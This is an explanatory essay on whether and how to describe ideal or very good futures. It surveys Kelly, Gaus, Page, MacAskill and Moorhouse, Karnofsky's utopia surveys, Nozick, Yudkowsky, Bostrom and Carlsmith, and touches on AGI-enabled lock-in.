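Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better each year and never arrives at a final state. In *The Inevitable* (2016) he argues that new technologies create almost as many problems as they solve, but that the small surplus of benefits accumulates. If a society's goodness could be measured, a gain of 1 per cent a year would make it 2.7 times as good after 100 years and about 145 times as good after 500.

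Kelly's idea is more hopeful than Popper's but offers less guidance. Popper explains how reformers could discover that a change had made things worse, whereas Kelly describes a pattern he sees in history. The arithmetic works only if some small improvement is always available. A society may reach a point where every small change would make things worse, even though a much better arrangement exists.

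### Improving steps that lead the wrong way

An invented country has eight provinces. Three have adopted a common legal code, and the others keep their own laws. The mixture causes disputes that would end if all eight provinces adopted the code. The country can change the law in one province at a time. The table scores each possible arrangement from 0 to 100.

| Provinces with the common code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
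|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 60 | 56 | 51 | 45 | 38 | 34 | 42 | 65 | 100 |

The country starts at 45. Extending the code to a fourth province would reduce the value to 38, while repealing it in one province would raise the value to 51. Two more repeals would raise it to 56 and then 60. Each repeal is an improvement, but it also takes the country further from the arrangement worth 100. Once no province has the code, the only possible step is back down to 56, so a government that accepts only improvements will stay at 60. An arrangement like this, better than all its neighbours but not the best, is called a local peak.

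Now suppose each step takes ten years. If the country extends the code instead, it passes through decades worth 38, 34, 42, 65 and 100. After fifty years its total is 279, slightly behind the 287 for repeal, and it moves ahead in the sixth decade. Many of the people who are worse off at first will not live to see the benefit. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) raises this kind of sacrifice as an objection to Sen and concludes that comparative theories of justice do need an account of the ideal.

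The example doesn't quite support that conclusion. Each comparison is correct, and we can tell that eight provinces with the code are better than none without asking whether a third arrangement would be better still. The government's mistake is to compare only neighbouring arrangements. It needs to know that a much better one exists and how to get there. That is more than Kelly offers, but it doesn't require a description of the best possible society.

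The philosopher Gerald Gaus used landscapes of this sort in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) to ask when an ideal is useful. Wiens (2017) explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* that Gaus gives every possible society a height, which is how just it is, and a location, which depends on how similar its institutions are to those of other societies. If the landscape has a single peak, like Mount Fuji, reformers can reach the top by always climbing. In an extremely rugged landscape, societies with almost the same institutions differ greatly in justice, so no one can navigate without a perfectly accurate map. An ideal is a useful guide only between these extremes, where nearby societies are usually similar in justice but climbing may still lead to a lower peak.

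Real landscapes are probably rugged because institutions affect one another. In Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018), the complexity researcher Scott Page gives the example of a university that must assign professors to courses. If students bid for places, administrators can see which professors they want and assign them well. Without the bidding, administrators would decide badly, and a vote among the professors might work better. The best way to assign professors therefore depends on how the university allots places to students. Page doesn't think societies should try to remove such interactions, because they also let institutions achieve more together than separately.

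Page imagines a society that must choose a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote for each of ten tasks, which makes 59,049 possible arrangements. Suppose the ideal arrangement scores 100 for justice. One alternative differs from it in two tasks and scores 80, and another differs in eight and scores 90. A society that can move to either must choose between more justice now and being closer to the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice".

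### What nobody can see from here

Gaus doubts that we can reliably judge how just an unfamiliar society would be. To do so, we have to predict how its institutions would work together and how people would behave under them. Our predictions are worst for the societies least like our own, which are usually the ones political philosophers describe as ideal. If our judgments were reliable, a society with a long future would often do well to accept less justice for a time in order to reach a more just arrangement.

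Someone might doubt that universal adoption in the invented country would be worth 100. Suppose it would be worth only 30 if the lawyers' predictions are wrong. Over a very long period the losses from the transition hardly matter, so universal adoption has a higher expected value than the safe 60 if the predictions have more than a 43 per cent chance of being right. But that threshold is useful only to people who have some basis for estimating the chance. They may have none for a society unlike any that has existed, and they would then be giving up a fairly certain improvement for a guess.

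People can sometimes see how a large change will turn out before they make it. In 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day, a reform that would have been disastrous if drivers had switched one at a time. Swedes knew what to expect because their neighbours already drove on the right. Nobody can observe the societies of the far future in this way.

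Ignorance of distant societies is a problem for gradual reformers too. When no small change would improve their society further, they cannot tell whether a very different society would be much better or whether no better one exists. Many generations of small steps can also take a society as far from its starting point as a revolution would, so people who refuse to think about distant arrangements may still end up living in one. They will have learned about each stage by living in it, which is a real advantage over the utopian planner, but by then they may no longer be able to reach a better arrangement.

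Gaus's solution is an open society in which people with different outlooks explore different possibilities. Page's work with the economist Lu Hong helps explain why this might succeed. An arrangement that looks like a local peak to one person may not look like one to somebody who classifies institutions differently and so considers other changes. With enough variety, the group gets stuck only at the highest peak. But Gaus points out that what one person sees as a small change may look to another like a large change with unpredictable results, so the group struggles to evaluate the proposals that variety produces. People who see the world differently may also disagree about which peak is highest.

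Page adds a difficulty that Gaus does not solve. With twenty institutions, there are 190 ways to choose two to change together and 4,845 ways to choose four. The more rugged the landscape, the more changes people must consider at once, and the harder it is to predict the effect of any of those changes. New technology and population growth also keep reshaping the landscape, so the best arrangement today may be a bad one later. Page concludes that societies should find varied ways of discovering nearby improvements instead of pursuing an ideal that keeps changing.

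Wiens objects that Gaus's model shows how to navigate once every society has a score, but gives little account of how anyone could justify the scores. This matters at least as much for the long-run future, because Ana and Ben disagree about how high a future should score even when they agree on everything that would happen in it.

### Reasons to wait

The people best placed to describe an ideal future may not have been born yet. One reason to leave the task to them is that existential risk is more urgent. Extinction would end all work on this question, while survivors could return to it later. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first make itself safe and then undertake a long reflection, a stable period in which it works out what to do with its future.

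Urgency is a good reason to spend more on preventing extinction than on describing good futures, but a weaker reason to spend nothing on describing them. Skoglund and Erkers ask only for enough to get clearer about the question. Having a few dozen philosophers and social scientists study it would take little away from work on pandemics or nuclear war.

Another reason to wait is that later people will know more. They will have better evidence about which institutions work, and some of them will have lived in ways that people today can't imagine and could report what those lives are like. They may also reason better. Nick Bostrom, whom MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse quote, compares the greatest human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. If he is right, one year of work by much more intelligent people or machines could be worth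 more than a century of ours.

Waiting would be even more attractive if moral views converged, because later generations would then agree on what to do with their greater knowledge. Much present disagreement is about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could lead them to agree.

### Whether later people would agree

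MacAskill and Moorhouse examine these hopes in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They begin from an earlier claim in the same series, *Better Futures* (2025), that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value available. A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for the ones that do. So they ask whether people in the future would aim at a near-best future, meaning one that achieves most of the value of the best feasible future.

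In their most demanding version of convergence, most people with power come to hold accurate moral views and want to act on them. They think this is unlikely, even without a catastrophe or early lock-in.

People today agree about a great deal, including the value of health and wealth, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support building hospitals. If technology allowed each of them to create the life they consider ideal, the first might produce undifferentiated bliss and the second something quite different. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

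They have little more confidence in moral progress. Many victims of past injustice helped to end it by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens on factory farms and people who don't yet exist can't do that, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain about their treatment. Some apparent progress also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church renounced polygamy in 1890 after the US government pressed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

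Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might not ask them the right questions or welcome the answers. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead them to give the money to strangers instead. Greater wealth might not make people more altruistic either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn at a 5 per cent return.

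Some writers doubt that reflection would lead people to pursue the same goals, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people wouldn't want to act on it, or would prefer not to learn it. If there aren't, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up in the same place. Even two people who came to think that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of mind should have them.

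### Bargaining as a substitute for agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about partial convergence, in which a minority reaches the right view, wants to act on it, and bargains with everyone else. Bargaining could work well because people often want different things.

Suppose two groups are going to settle a hundred galaxies, including our own. Traditionalists care only about our galaxy, while Expansionists value all galaxies equally. The Traditionalists have nine-tenths of the power, so they receive nine-tenths of each galaxy. This gives them 90 per cent of what they want and the Expansionists 10 per cent. But if the Expansionists trade their tenth of our galaxy for the Traditionalists' share of the other ninety-nine, the Traditionalists get everything they want and the Expansionists get 99 per cent, even though the groups have agreed only on the trade.

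The bargain fails if the Traditionalists also start to value every galaxy equally but want to use them for something the Expansionists consider worthless. Neither group can then gain by swapping galaxies, and if the Expansionists are right about value, the future achieves only a tenth of the value it could. Similar views can therefore be harder to reconcile than very different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who want to devote resources to worshipping different gods. Sometimes one project can satisfy both sides, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such projects would be common among people who want as much as possible of one very specific thing.

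Existing disagreements suggest who the parties might be. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope humanity will have a worthy successor. The two groups could work together to prevent disasters and still disagree deeply about what should come next, as Ana and Ben do.

Threats are a further danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. He may lose most of his resources if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he doesn't. On moral views that count suffering more heavily than happiness, even a few such threats, if carried out, could cancel most of the good in the future. Bargaining also does badly if a majority can ban what a minority values, or if a handful of people hold all the power, because the right moral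 view may then have no one to represent it.

MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments about convergence and trade. These figures are judgements rather than model outputs, and they depend on the claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Skoglund and Erkers's standard is easier to meet, since a future can be far better than the expected one and still miss most of what is possible.

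The essay gives only mixed support for waiting. More time alone probably won't bring people to agree on the ideal, but people today don't agree on it either, so a description written now would face the same disagreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a reason to act as if broad convergence will happen. If it won't, a person's main hope of getting the future they want is to gain power. In their example, someone who increases their power a hundredfold still secures only a millionth of the value they would get by controlling everything. Ordinary efforts to protect or improve a future that many people would endorse could easily achieve more.

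### Lock-in could come first

Waiting makes sense only if later people will still be free to choose. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that they may not be. He borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which is based on uncertainty about the long-run future. Some feature of that future could turn out in many ways before a lock-in, but far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. Society may still change, but within narrower limits.

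In the past, rulers died, their children had different values, and rivals or new inventions overturned their plans. MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, could remove these obstacles. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. If later versions began to interpret the constitution differently, the government could check them against a stored copy of the original AGI. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design citizens who never want to rebel. If groups can easily defend the distant star systems they settle, the first division of space could last almost for ever.

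Nobody would need all these powers at the start. A regime that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this reaching "escape velocity". Ten such periods add up to more than 10,000 years. But the regime has to succeed every time. With a 90 per cent chance of success in each period, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. So the argument works only if each success makes the next more likely. Better technology might make that possible, but past rulers did not manage it.

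How soon this could matter depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows. Lock-in would also require someone to want it and succeed. MacAskill expects some people would at least try, because rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. In the early thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

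In *If future humans were in the driver's seat instead*, a contributor to the effective altruism forum considers it "plausible but unlikely" that an extreme lock-in will follow soon after machines make most human labour obsolete, though some milder forms seem likely. The contributor also asks whether another century of research on controlling AI would make lock-in more likely. It could, since any technique that makes an AI reliably follow instructions would also help a government build a reliable enforcer.

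Sceptics draw their strongest evidence from history. Almost no ruler has controlled events even a few centuries later, and the effects of most reforms seem to fade. On this view, preventing extinction is a special case because its effects are certain to last. MacAskill answers that history could be like a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves unpredictably until it settles. He also questions whether extinction is so special. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no one on Earth did. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, so its value would depend partly on whether humans would do better than their replacements.

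The same point applies to people who want to stop AI systems from taking over. Such systems would probably build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who prefers a human one is claiming that some lasting civilisations are better than others. They can't also say that the quality of distant civilisations is impossible to predict.

Even if lock-in is a serious danger, it does not follow that people should hurry to describe the ideal. A government able to entrench its values would be more dangerous if it had a detailed blueprint it believed in, and any blueprint written now probably contains mistakes. The danger may instead be a reason to keep power dispersed and decisions reversible. But that policy also involves choices about the future, such as who may settle space and which laws an AGI should enforce, and a rule that no one may entrench their values would itself have to be entrenched. These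 choices require some idea of a good position from which to continue, which MacAskill calls viatopia, even if nobody can yet describe the ideal.

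## The case for describing good futures directly

Some writers think people can describe a very good future now and ought to try. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, argues that anyone who considers only how badly things could go will misjudge how much depends on humanity's survival. People who find every picture of a wonderful future absurd may give up on the long run and turn to nearer problems. Karnofsky looked for serious debate about where society should be heading and found little beyond literary criticism. He attributes this to the fact that describing even a very good society makes it sound bad. If he is right, much of the difficulty lies in how people describe good futures, and better methods could reduce it.

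### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day at jobs they choose and spend the rest of their time on music, sport and other interests. Each of these features sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and half-hearted games of tennis. He likes the community even less for raising children together, treating personal thanks as taboo, and having counsellors who help members follow its code. These details remind him of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

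He thinks utopias sound dull because they leave out conflict. People take satisfaction in overcoming difficulties and often become friends by facing them together, and a lot of humour is at somebody's expense. George Orwell made a similar complaint in the 1940s. According to *The Utopian Imagination*, a 2024 post on a philosophy blog, the exciting passages in utopian novels are usually about familiar kinds of trouble. Farrell (2023), in *The Utopian Dilemma in the Western Political Imagination*, describes the task as imagining a world without heroes.

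Utopias also sound homogeneous. A vivid description has to show people living in a particular way. Most readers would not choose that way of life, and a world where everyone lives it seems totalitarian. Utopias sound alien too, because an invented world always seems to lack some of the many things people value about their present lives but could not list. On Karnofsky's reading, Huxley hardly had to change a utopia to make it a dystopia. He only drew attention to the sameness and lack of struggle in a world of peace and plenty. In Brave New World, for example, a boy recalls with horror that he once waited nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted.

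A short description can make a tolerable society sound horrible, so readers' dislike of these societies is weak evidence that they would be bad places to live. In a rich country today, the state makes children spend their days in rooms with others of the same age. Adults sit for hours in front of glowing panels and carry smaller ones that record where they go. When people grow old, strangers often look after them for money. This description is roughly true and might appal a reader from the year 1000, yet few people now would trade places with that reader. Skinner's community may still be unpleasant, but Karnofsky was reacting to an encyclopedia's summary of the novel, which may have made it sound worse.

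The economist Robin Hanson has a less comfortable explanation. In a blog passage quoted in Karnofsky's *Utopia links*, he calls people's allegiance to utopia "paper thin". He says they praise peace and fraternity because it makes them look good, but crave fights in which they might rise above others. If so, more skilful writing won't help, because people would miss something they really want. Some of Karnofsky's examples suggest a partial answer, which is that a society could abolish hunger and still have winners and losers. Television series such as *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso* get most of their drama from contests and relationships, with little violence or threat of poverty.

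A writer can avoid these problems by leaving out daily life and promising only that everyone will be free to live as they like. Readers can then imagine keeping whatever they enjoy now, but the promise isn't very compelling because it gives them nothing definite to picture. Karnofsky describes this as a dilemma, because more concrete visions repel readers.

### What survey respondents liked

Karnofsky had asked several hundred people to rate visions of utopia on a five-point scale. He used the most appealing ones he could find in existing writing and added some of his own. The participants, whom he recruited through the online survey service Positly, overwhelmingly identified with the political left. They also rated single traits that a utopia might have, as Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia*. Neither essay gives the exact size of the sample or the number of visions and traits.

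| What people rated | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Every complete vision | Below 4 |
| "no one goes hungry" | 4.5 or more |
| "there is no violent conflict" | 4.5 or more |
| "there is no discrimination by race or gender" | 4.5 or more |

The vision that did best was about freedom. People may do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life. They can buy and sell whatever they like and choose their own daily activities and their children's education. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want, and everyone is happy and has strong friendships. Karnofsky had not expected left-leaning respondents to prefer this vision. Another vision, which he wrote around government, did very badly.

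The result is hard to interpret because the text describes happiness and wealth as well as freedom. A version that didn't mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment came third, so freedom evidently had some appeal of its own. But even that version suggests abundance, because people who are short of money can't do whatever they want.

Arithmetic could explain part of the gap between ratings of single traits and ratings of complete visions. Suppose a vision has eight traits and each reader has a 90 per cent chance of liking each trait, independent of the others. Readers rate a single trait 5 if they like it and 2 if they don't, so it averages 4.7. They rate the complete vision 5 if they like all eight traits and 3 otherwise. Only 43 per cent like all eight, so the vision averages about 3.9. This happens because different people dislike different traits. If the same tenth of readers disliked all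 eight, the vision would average 4.8.

Single traits also leave out trade-offs. People can want an end to hunger without considering who will grow the food or what will happen to those who refuse to work. *Call for submissions choice of futures survey questions* outlines a survey to find out how much of one goal people would give up for a competing one. A commenter on *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a post about small online polls, also suggests that people dislike proposals that sound too good to be true because whoever makes them is probably foolish or manipulative.

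An average score can also hide a split in opinion. A 3.8 could mean that most people mildly liked a vision, or that 70 per cent gave it 5 and 30 per cent gave it 1. In the second case, a world in which the two groups could live apart might please nearly everyone.

An online survey of this kind can't show what the public as a whole wants, and it records reactions to a few sentences people have just read. A commenter on *The long-term future*, another Positly survey, makes a similar point about respondents who had read two articles favourable to longtermism before giving their views. The commenter suggests a nationally representative sample or a randomised trial. A trial could test Karnofsky's diagnosis directly by randomly assigning readers one of two descriptions of the same society, one written as a list of rules and the other as an ordinary day in someone's life. If the scores differed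 greatly, much of what the survey measured would be due to the wording.

*Will Earth be a utopia for humans*, an online forecasting question, sets a more demanding test. Ten thousand randomly chosen adults from 2023 would visit the future society for a year, and it would count as a utopia only if at least four-fifths of those who answered an anonymous survey on their return judged it favourably. Visitors would learn much that readers can't. But nobody can run the test, and a year there might change the visitors' values. Their approval also wouldn't show that the society was good, since More's first readers might have approved of his *Utopia* even though it had slaves.

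### Four worlds and a waiting room

Karnofsky responds to the dilemma by describing several worlds, from conservative to radical, and letting readers look for the balance they prefer. The conservative end is today's world without cancer, which almost everyone would find unobjectionable but uninspiring. Readers can improve this world by removing other things they consider plainly bad. At the radical end, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time. That world keeps nothing of present life, and many people would call it a dystopia.

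Karnofsky puts two worlds between these extremes. In the more conservative one, nobody needs to work for food or medical care, and people make art, games and scientific discoveries far more ambitious than today's. A "song" might be a simulation in which the listener lives through the first fifty years of someone's life, including a long marriage and a painful divorce, and then walks into a bar where a band plays exactly the right music. People still compete, envy one another and fail. In the more radical world, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone much calmer, so failure hurts less. He admits that this also makes the world feel a little more dull, homogeneous and alien.

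He then combines the worlds. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors.

| Door | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disease, hunger, violence, racism and sexism disappear | Almost everything else |
| 2 | Everyone lives in constant pleasure or serenity | Almost nothing |
| 3 | Material need disappears, and art, games and science become far more ambitious | Careers, competition, jealousy and disappointment |
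| 4 | The same changes as behind door 3, with much greater calm | Careers and competition, with less suffering |

People choose a door and a rule for reconsidering. One person might choose to remember the waiting room and return at any time by silently reciting a code, while another might prefer to forget it and return after ten years. People live long enough to try each door about twice, for sixty or seventy years each time, and anyone can add a world of their own design to the four. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although he wouldn't say that about any of the worlds behind the doors.

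Much depends on the rule for reconsidering. A person who comes back from ten years of bliss behind door 2 may immediately ask to return, and it will be hard to tell whether she has learned that bliss is best or has lost interest in everything else. The same problem arises with Paul's vampires. People who had tried all four worlds would be better judges than survey respondents, but the order they tried them in might affect their verdict.

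Even so, the spectrum turns a vague question into one that people can answer. Someone who can't say what utopia is may be able to say whether they would give up ambition and jealousy to be rid of most disappointment. Karnofsky also makes the falsifiable claim that each reader would find some point on the spectrum satisfying.

He expects societies to improve through many small decisions, with some people trying a change and others refusing it, rather than by building any of these worlds from a plan. He thinks the result could be far better than anything we can imagine now. On practical reform he is therefore close to Popper and Kelly. He wants good futures described mainly so that people will believe a very good future is possible and care about losing it.

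### Nozick's framework

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more systematic way of letting people choose. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for all of them. He thinks not, and concludes that utopia must be a framework within which people can form many different communities, join any that will accept them, and leave.

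Nozick explains the idea with a thought experiment in which you can create any world by imagining it, but everyone in it has the same power and can leave for a world of their own. If you imagined a thousand devoted servants, they would imagine something better and leave. A world is stable only if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather live in and where the other inhabitants would also choose to stay.

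This condition limits what anyone can demand. Suppose the members of a community produce 1,000 units of benefit without Mira and 1,030 with her. If she asks for 50, the others are left with 980, so they would do better without her. If several communities would each gain 30 from her arrival, competition will push their offers up towards 30. So in a stable world, everyone gets roughly what they add.

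Nozick contrasts designing a society with filtering. Designers have to know in advance which arrangement is best. With filtering, people try many arrangements, abandon the ones they dislike, and copy or modify the rest. A community in Nozick's framework can be as strict or as egalitarian as its members wish, as long as it doesn't force anyone to join. Nozick could therefore welcome people who try to persuade the whole world to adopt a single way of life, but not people who would impose one.

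Leaving a community, which is easy in the thought experiment, is often hard in reality. People have jobs, relatives and debts, and they may find no better community that will accept them. Children don't choose where they start and may never hear about the alternatives. Exit can also destroy arrangements that most members want. Suppose a community of a hundred taxes its ten richest members to support its ten poorest. If the ten richest leave for a place without the tax, the support ends, even if the other ninety wanted to keep it. In *Utopia and Liberty*, Widmer regards Nozick's pluralism as false.

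These objections suggest questions that social scientists could study, such as how much money and knowledge people need before they are truly free to leave, and which kinds of community survive when people have that freedom. However, the framework shares a common weakness of abstract visions: it allows people to choose how to live without describing what would be worth choosing, particularly once the problems that now fill their days are gone.

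### What there would be to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, published a series of essays on what he called "fun theory", mostly in late 2008 and early 2009. He asks whether people in a very good future would run out of worthwhile things to do, and how they could avoid that. One of his rules for writers is to imagine a typical day for someone who has lived in utopia for a long time. Good news is exciting on the day it arrives, but people get used to it, so a description that includes only relief from present troubles leaves out nearly all of that person's life.

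Yudkowsky thinks people need challenges that stretch them and new things to learn from. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to take intense pleasure in carving table legs, and who has made many thousands of them. The character isn't bored, but Yudkowsky still finds the life a poor one because after a while there is nothing left to learn from the next leg. Technology might remove the feeling of boredom without removing the repetition that makes boredom appropriate.

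He then asks whether, as minds become more intelligent, the supply of worthwhile novelty would grow faster than their ability to exhaust it. As a toy model, suppose a mind with capacity n can find 2ⁿ patterns worth learning. At 1,000 patterns a year, a mind with a capacity of 20 would finish in about a thousand years. A mind with a capacity of 30 that learned ten times as fast would need more than 100,000 years. But if the number of patterns grew only as n², it would rise from 400 to 900 between the two minds, and the faster mind would finish sooner. Mathematicians could work out a good deal about how patterns multiply, but not how many of them are worth learning.

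Yudkowsky also expects a good future to be frightening in places, just as some of our best customs would shock a visitor from the eighteenth century. As an exercise, he proposes describing a utopia, a dystopia, and a "weirdtopia", which should sound strange and perhaps wrong at first but turn out to be better than the obvious ideal. This counters writers' habit of projecting present opinions onto the future. But many bad societies would also sound strange and wrong, so writers still need an argument that the one they describe is good.

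Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where technology has advanced about as far as it can and society is well governed. Losing paid work would be the lesser problem, since retired people often live well without it. In Bostrom's "solved world", most unpaid effort would be unnecessary too. People who exercise to stay healthy could take a pill instead. People who enjoy choosing presents would know that a machine could choose better ones, and perhaps a machine could also do much of a parent's work better. Almost nobody would need to do anything as a means to something else.

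A participant in *icely's shortform*, a 2026 thread on the LessWrong forum, illustrates the problem with a utopia for cars. It might be a universe full of car washes, with a few roads that are fun to drive on. This seems a poor use of a universe, but it's hard to think of a better one from a car's point of view. The participant thinks people face a similar difficulty because they are also machines for doing things.

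Bostrom replies that people in a solved world could still feel intense pleasure, give their full attention to beauty and truth, and do things for their own sake. They could also create purposes, such as getting a golf ball into a hole in few strokes. A golfer can't hand this task to a robot, because using one would not count as playing golf. Other purposes could come from relationships and traditions. For example, a machine can't keep your promise to your grandmother that you would tend her grave yourself.

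Some readers will feel that a purpose invented to fill the time is a poor substitute for one that matters already. Bostrom's distinctions help locate that disagreement. People can ask whether the value of an activity, such as teaching a child to read, lies in the result, in the experience, or in a particular person's having done it. If only the result matters, a machine could take over and nothing would be lost. Parents who think something would be lost have learned that they also value the experience or who does the teaching.

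### Beyond what people can picture

All these descriptions may still understate how good the future could be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates concrete utopias, which people imagine in specific and human terms, from sublime ones, which emphasise how far the future would exceed our understanding. In one concrete utopia, a friend of his sits on a giant pile of pizza and plays video games all day, though the friend may have been joking. Carlsmith objects that concrete utopias are too small and familiar. He cites Bostrom's comparison to apes who are deciding whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas among the advantages. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes would have missed nearly everything that matters about being human.

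Sublime utopias avoid this mistake but risk being too vague to mean anything. Carlsmith compares "eternal union with God" with a heaven where people see their families again. The first is less parochial but much less exciting. He suggests starting from life's best moments, such as times of great love, joy or beauty, and asking what it would be like to go much further in the same direction. Those moments show that life can be at least that good. He expects that much better experiences are possible, because small differences in brain chemistry already make large differences to how life feels, and brains are far from the limits of what physics allows.

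The inference supports claims about what is physically possible better than claims about what is valuable. A brain might be able to sustain a hundred times the joy of a person's happiest day, but it doesn't follow that such a life would be a hundred times better, or better at all if it left no room for anything else. Carlsmith allows for this, and thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that human values turn out to be small. People can still use his method to examine what made their best moments good, and whether more of it would be good without the contrast of ordinary life.

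Carlsmith, like Ord, would leave the details of utopia to a wiser and safer species. He wants people today to keep only a rough sense of how good life could be. Someone can therefore accept everything he says about utopia and still think that detailed description should wait.

### Worlds with dates

Other writers have described nearer futures in more detail. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, ran a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. The rules required every entry to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. The United States, the European Union and China had to be in an uneasy balance, and the world could not be a dystopia or have suffered a major war or other global catastrophe. Each team submitted a timeline starting in 2022, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to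 a set of questions and an original work in another medium. The judges wanted worlds that were plausible, hopeful and consistent.

*Peace Through Prophecy*, one of the prize-winning entries, imagines a future in which better institutions help humanity coordinate. These include prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. A government might, for instance, compare how traders expect two policies to affect poverty. A critic can challenge a specific part of such a proposal, perhaps by asking whether many people would bet on results twenty years away.

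Dates also let readers check the early years of a timeline against what happened, which most writing about utopia doesn't allow. But a failed prediction about 2026 wouldn't show that the society described for 2045 was undesirable. Under the contest's rules, entrants were also to assume that humanity had avoided the worst disasters, so they could win without explaining convincingly how it had.

Erkers has since done this kind of work with Linda Petrini. Their *AI Pathways* (2025) describes two versions of 2035. In one, people build AI tools for particular purposes and hold back from general-purpose agents. In the other, they spread control of the technology widely and prioritize defensive uses. Because the scenarios are set in the same year but depend on different choices, readers can compare them without deciding whether either is ideal.

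Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) covers a much longer period. Nardo considers a future in which people with familiar values control resources close to Earth, while people with more exotic values receive distant galaxies. This arrangement resembles the bargain between the Traditionalists and the Expansionists, and it fails under the same conditions.

There are now many attempts to describe good futures directly. A participant in the thread icely started points to dozens of essays in *The Elysian* and more than seventy posts by Max Harms. The same person says that no concrete description of utopia pleases everyone, but sees no reason for that to stop anyone from writing another. Someone else doubts that a finished picture is possible, because extremely good worlds would be far beyond ours in development and still changing.

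The thread also gives a reason to doubt promises of unlimited plenty. If 8 billion people doubled in number every generation, they would outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe after about 233 generations, or some 6,000 years. A society can't promise every future person both great wealth and complete freedom to have children unless most people choose small families. The vision that scored best in Karnofsky's survey includes wealth and a great deal of freedom, so anyone who wanted to make it last would have to say what happens to population.

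### Ideal theories of AI governance

Rory Gillis defends a narrower kind of description, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe called "AI ideal governance" in 2018. Researchers who work on it ask what the institutions that govern AI should eventually look like, whereas other AI governance researchers usually begin with existing laws, companies and incentives. For example, they might draft the constitution of a private laboratory committed to safety. Gillis considers whether such theories are dangerous, discouraging or useless.

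Theories of this kind might be dangerous because they impose one way of life on everyone. Gillis points out that a plan for institutions can leave people's private lives alone, and he takes the success of the freedom-centred vision in Karnofsky's survey as evidence that utopias can respect differences. The survey is fair evidence that people like such a vision, but not that it would work, since people who want to live very differently may still disagree about how to share resources.

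An attractive ideal might also lead people to excuse present suffering for the sake of the future, as Berlin and Popper feared. Gillis answers that people can treat an ideal as a possible goal and change it if they think of a better one. This advice is sensible, but the people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to follow it. He is more persuasive when he compares ideal theories to thought experiments. Without building anything, a theorist can design an institution that protects one value, such as privacy, as fully as possible and see which other values it compromises.

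Gillis accepts that a distant ideal can make people despair of the present, and that fear of extinction may motivate more people to act. He thinks hopeful visions will still motivate some people, and cites Al Gore's enthusiastic descriptions of a worldwide information network in the 1990s. He also concedes that theories that seem weird may not work. A commenter argues that almost any detailed account of a world with advanced AI will seem weird. Researchers who need the trust of governments may therefore lose some of it by publishing such accounts.

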